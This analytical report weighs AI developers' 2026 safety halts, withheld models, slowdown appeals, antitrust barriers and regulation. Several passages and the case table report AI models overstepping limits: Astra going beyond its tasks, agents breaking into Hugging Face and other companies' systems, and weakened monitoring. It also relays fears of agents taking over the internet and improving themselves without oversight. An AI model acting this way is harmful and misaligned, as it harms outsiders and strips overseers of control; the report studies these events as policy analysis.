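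It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had fully corrected the earlier faults. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the new Astra often went beyond its task and seemed "pretty misaligned" to him, and that most of the feedback on it was negative. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models pleasant to work with. These impressions don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would have compared with the canceled model on the same tests.

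### Stricter requirements and slower releases

On November 18, OpenAI explained its new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release.

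The move to internal use is a large step because staff can then connect the model to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment beforehand and monitors everything it does afterward. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The paper called a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation, an aspiration for now.

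OpenAI's release dates are consistent with the claim that it has slowed down, but don't prove it. At least 67 days passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 29 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. But OpenAI took 97 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, before it had any of these requirements. A better test would be how often its reviews change a planned release date, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the only clear example so far.

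### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team in contact with it. The companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptography, and the companies had told the government about them. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

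In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Neither has announced a limit on training or published the cost of these measures, which is probably small compared with the cost of stopping the research.

A company can have good reason not to pause. If other researchers will soon find the same weaknesses, finding them early leaves time to replace the vulnerable systems. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since discoveries may not stay in one country or a few companies. The companies may have had equally good reasons for continuing, but they also had a competitive one, and it is too early to tell which mattered more.

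### Real costs and short delays

The moderates can point to sacrifices that the companies made before they were certain of the danger. OpenAI halted training twice while it had close competitors, which few people had expected. The August halt appears to meet the broad terms of Kalshi's contract on a safety pause, which traders had priced at 10% in June.

The pessimists can reply that the halts were short. The two-week pause and the September halt total 25 days, which overstates the time lost because other work continued. Twenty-five days is less than half of the shortest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C, two months, and very little compared with Yudkowsky's two years for rivals to catch up.

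The two halts are also weaker evidence of how companies respond to dangers that have appeared only in tests, because both followed actual security failures, and the July attack had harmed outsiders. Almost any company would switch off software that was breaking into other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits. Astra is more informative because OpenAI restricted work on it before it had hurt anyone.

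Skipping a release may not slow development. If engineers stop refining one model and start on a stronger one, the public waits a few weeks, but the company's best internal system may improve just as fast. So the large reinforcement learning run that OpenAI put on hold in August may matter more than the canceled model. OpenAI gave no date then for resuming the run. Frontier training reportedly restarted in October, but it is unclear whether that included this run. If it stayed on hold for months, OpenAI showed more restraint than these figures suggest.

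The table places each case at the highest step it reached on the ladder of restraint.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Length of delay or halt | Training and internal use | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's testers, then users | None before launch; withdrawn after a few days | Continued | None at launch; later withdrawal |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's testers | None known | Continued | Adding safeguards |
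| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI | None known | Continued | Adding safeguards |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI | About three weeks | Continued | Delaying a release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's testers | No general release | Continued | Withholding, except from selected users |
| OpenAI after the July 2026 break-in | OpenAI's staff | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Partly stopped | Halting some training |
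| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's testers | Up to five weeks from warning to release | Partly stopped | Halting some training |
| OpenAI's September 2026 incident | OpenAI's monitoring system | 11 days by the most detailed account | Stopped for the most capable models | Halting some training |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models, 2026 | Mostly the companies | No halt known | No stop known | Disclosing |
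| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Permanent; stronger successor within seven weeks of the planned launch | Training resumed October 1; internal use of this model unclear | Withholding a model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's weaker monitoring, November 2026 | OpenAI's testers | None known | Continued | Disclosing |
| Cryptography research, December 2026 | The companies and the NSA | No pause | No stop announced | Adding safeguards |

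## Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026 while its rivals carried on. In the same months, its leaders and those rivals said that a real slowdown would have to include everyone. In February, Anthropic had given a similar reason for dropping its general pause commitment. This position is conditional restraint, a willingness to slow down if others do the same.

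### What a company wants most

Whether such an offer can work depends on the company's preferences. The table ranks four outcomes for Larkfield from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) under three sets of preferences. Its rival has the same preferences in each case.

| Outcome | Larkfield most wants a joint slowdown | Larkfield most wants to race while its rival slows | Larkfield prefers racing whatever happens |
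|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Larkfield races, rival slows | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Larkfield slows, rival races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both companies most want a joint slowdown, game theorists call the situation an assurance game. Larkfield will slow down if it trusts its rival to do so. If the ranks are treated as payoffs and $p$ is the chance that the rival slows, slowing down is worth $4p+1(1-p)$ to Larkfield and racing is worth $3p+2(1-p)$, so it slows down when $p$ is above one half. If falling behind would ruin Larkfield, and is worth −5 instead of 1, it has to be 87.5% sure that its rival will slow down. The obstacle is trust, so inspectors who can report what each company is doing would help a great deal.

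If Larkfield would rather race even when its rival slows down, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is its better choice whatever the rival does, although both companies would prefer slowing together to racing together. Trust doesn't help, because Larkfield can overtake a rival that is certain to slow down. Enforcement does help, because a fine worth more than 1 for racing makes slowing down the better choice in every case. Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes slow down together without a fine, since each can threaten to go back to racing, but each still has to be able to see what the other is doing.

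A company may also prefer to race, perhaps because it expects to win or thinks the danger is small. It could still call for a joint slowdown if it didn't expect one to happen.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the industry's problem as a prisoner's dilemma because any company that slows alone risks defeat. But slowing alone is Larkfield's worst outcome under all three sets of preferences, so we can't tell from this complaint which situation the companies are in. Their response to rules that bind every company is better evidence, because only a company that prefers racing would lose from such rules. A company that wants a joint slowdown or is in a prisoner's dilemma would benefit.

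### The 2018 charter and the 2023 letter

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter that went further than conditional restraint. OpenAI was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In the terms of the race model, OpenAI was promising to have almost no enmity toward a careful rival.

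Under the charter's clause on helping a rival build AGI, OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough to succeeding. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, which made it less likely that a rival would build AGI first. In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

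OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noted that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mentioned stepping aside. They described working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That is closer to conditional restraint, and it doesn't oblige OpenAI to give up its place to anyone.

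The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose it if the companies didn't arrange it quickly. The letter quoted OpenAI's remark that leading projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of their computing power, and said that such an agreement was needed now.

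No leading company agreed to the pause. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded a competitor, xAI, the same year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right, but a pause would also have cost Anthropic sales just as it was launching Claude.

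### The appeals of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors with little human oversight.

A week after OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face, staff at several companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories at one count included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. It warned that AI research might soon run largely without people and accelerate beyond anyone's control. It also said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools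 for pacing that research.

The signatories therefore asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese business press article, describes this and the companies' support as major differences from the 2023 letter. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Mark Zuckerberg objected the same day that preaching doom and centralizing control was the greater danger, although his chief scientist had signed.

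John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge has some value in an assurance game, where a company may race only because it doesn't know that its rivals would prefer to slow down. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

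Pachocki published his own statement on September 6. Axios quotes him as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Amodei's essay followed on September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps. Every company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

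Altman agreed that same day and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). One company acted and its closest rival did the same within hours, which is how conditional restraint is supposed to work. This step required fairly little of the companies, but evaluators inside each one could provide the verification that a larger agreement would need.

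### The reply about China

Two days after Pachocki's statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the Trump administration's answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. If he is right, an agreement among American companies would leave out the most important competitor, China.

If companies slow down while a rival doesn't, the time they can gain before the rival catches up equals their lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and all drop to half speed, while a Chinese developer continues at full speed. It catches up after 12 months, in which the Americans have made progress that would have taken six months at full speed. They have gained six months, the same as if they had stopped completely.

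American companies could therefore slow down without China, but only for as long as their lead lasts. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To gain that time, the companies would need a lead that long, or China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacked chips. He wants both stricter export controls on chips and talks about safety. Axios reported that freely downloadable Chinese models were closing the gap, which makes the objection about China stronger for a long slowdown than for a short one.

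The US and Chinese governments have made a small start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Whether the companies may agree to slow down

No frontier developers have announced an agreement to slow down together. The closest thing to a joint commitment is the accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia accepted four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies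 should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, and its reported terms don't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

The companies say competition law is one reason they haven't gone further. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Amodei wrote that some conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from the government. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief said that joint work with two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun several weeks earlier.

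On September 18 four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The complaint also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026).

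Most experts oppose a special exemption from antitrust law. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected the views of antitrust specialists that November. Most thought ordinary law could distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, though many wanted the authorities to issue guidance, for example by telling companies in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One doubted that safety could justify restraining competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low prices led to unsafe structures, and the court rejected that defense.

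In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. The legal risk is probably serious for a private agreement to release models more slowly but much smaller for shared testing standards.

The companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from challengers. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to get an exemption through Congress, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request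 a ruse.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement among AI companies to slow down, but it doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone or rivals from jointly asking the government to slow them all down. If the companies want a joint slowdown, legislation is the safest route.

### Support for binding rules

The companies' record on legislation is mixed, and Anthropic's is the best of the large developers.

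California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was the hardest test of whether AI companies would support binding rules. It would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal and that the bill would slow innovation. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

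SB 53, its milder successor, became law a year later. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted similar European or federal arrangements.

New York's RAISE Act lost its most demanding provision before it became law. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. The governor negotiated a version without the ban, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the negotiated version.

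OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

The companies have also spent money on politics. OpenAI reported about $1.8 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million that opposes strict state regulation. Brockman used his own money, not OpenAI's. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million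 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

After Pachocki's statement, Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI's opposition is difficult to reconcile with its appeals, because an audit requirement applies to competitors too and would provide the verification that conditional restraint needs. A company might still have good reasons to prefer one national law to many state laws. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity because they were requesting regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

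Anthropic's requests have become more demanding. In September its head of public policy called for a national law that could block unsafe models. In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as opposing a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas or that would shield companies from lawsuits. These requests partly address GovAI's complaint in the spring that Anthropic wasn't pushing for regulation as hard as its own argument required.

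Amodei thinks Anthropic can best move the industry toward safer practices by leading it, and admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz still sees a contradiction, because a company that races to set a good example gives its rivals another reason to race.

### What the laws require

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model they release. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The final RAISE Act is similar.

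The European code requires more of companies that sign its safety chapter. They must set their own limit on acceptable risk in advance, and go ahead with a model only if they judge that its risk is within that limit.

Under these laws, a delay that a company's own framework requires no longer counts as voluntary restraint, and a company that fails to publish a safety report, as happened in 2025, could be breaking the law.

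The company still largely decides what goes into the framework, so writing a strict one remains voluntary. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, so the law may not cover some promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI also found that the Risk Reports Anthropic introduced when it dropped its pause commitment contain much the same information as the reports that regulators in California and Europe expect. Preparing them is therefore less of a concession than it seems, though publishing them is a real one.

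None of these laws requires anyone to slow down. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, but it has not become law. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban is close to Amodei's speed limit, but Amodei rejects a broader pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

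### Which forecast the appeals support

More than a thousand people who build AI systems wrote in the petition that competition discourages every company from slowing down alone. Pessimists can cite this admission because the race models predict it, but it is about equally likely under the moderates' forecast. The moderates had never denied this pressure. Karnofsky and METR, for example, thought in 2023 that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough without regulation.

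The timing supports the moderates' view. Soares had argued that a warning shot probably wouldn't make people much more cautious. Within two months of the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of rival companies publicly asked for a slower pace. Amodei's two reasons were the attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

The results of the appeals favor the pessimists. By early December they had produced outside evaluators, a non-binding accord and a lawsuit, but no common limit on speed. Suppose a moderate had given a 70% chance of such appeals after a serious incident, and a 75% chance of no joint slowdown or binding limit four months later. Suppose a pessimist had given 50% and 95%. The appeals would then favor the moderate by 1.4 to 1 and the lack of a slowdown or limit would favor the pessimist by about 1.3 to 1, so together they would barely change the odds.

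The claim that no company can slow down alone is also too strong. OpenAI did so twice in 2026 and was still releasing some of the strongest models in November, so short halts evidently did not put it far behind. The companies' argument is much more convincing for a slowdown of a year than for one of a few weeks.

Campos's forecast that companies would lobby for weak rules fits the record on legislation fairly well. Most of the large developers opposed the bill that could have blocked a release, and the laws that passed mainly hold companies to frameworks they write themselves. Anthropic, the main exception, has asked for a law that would let the government stop Anthropic's own models, but it hasn't yet had to choose between supporting a specific bill like that and keeping its lead.
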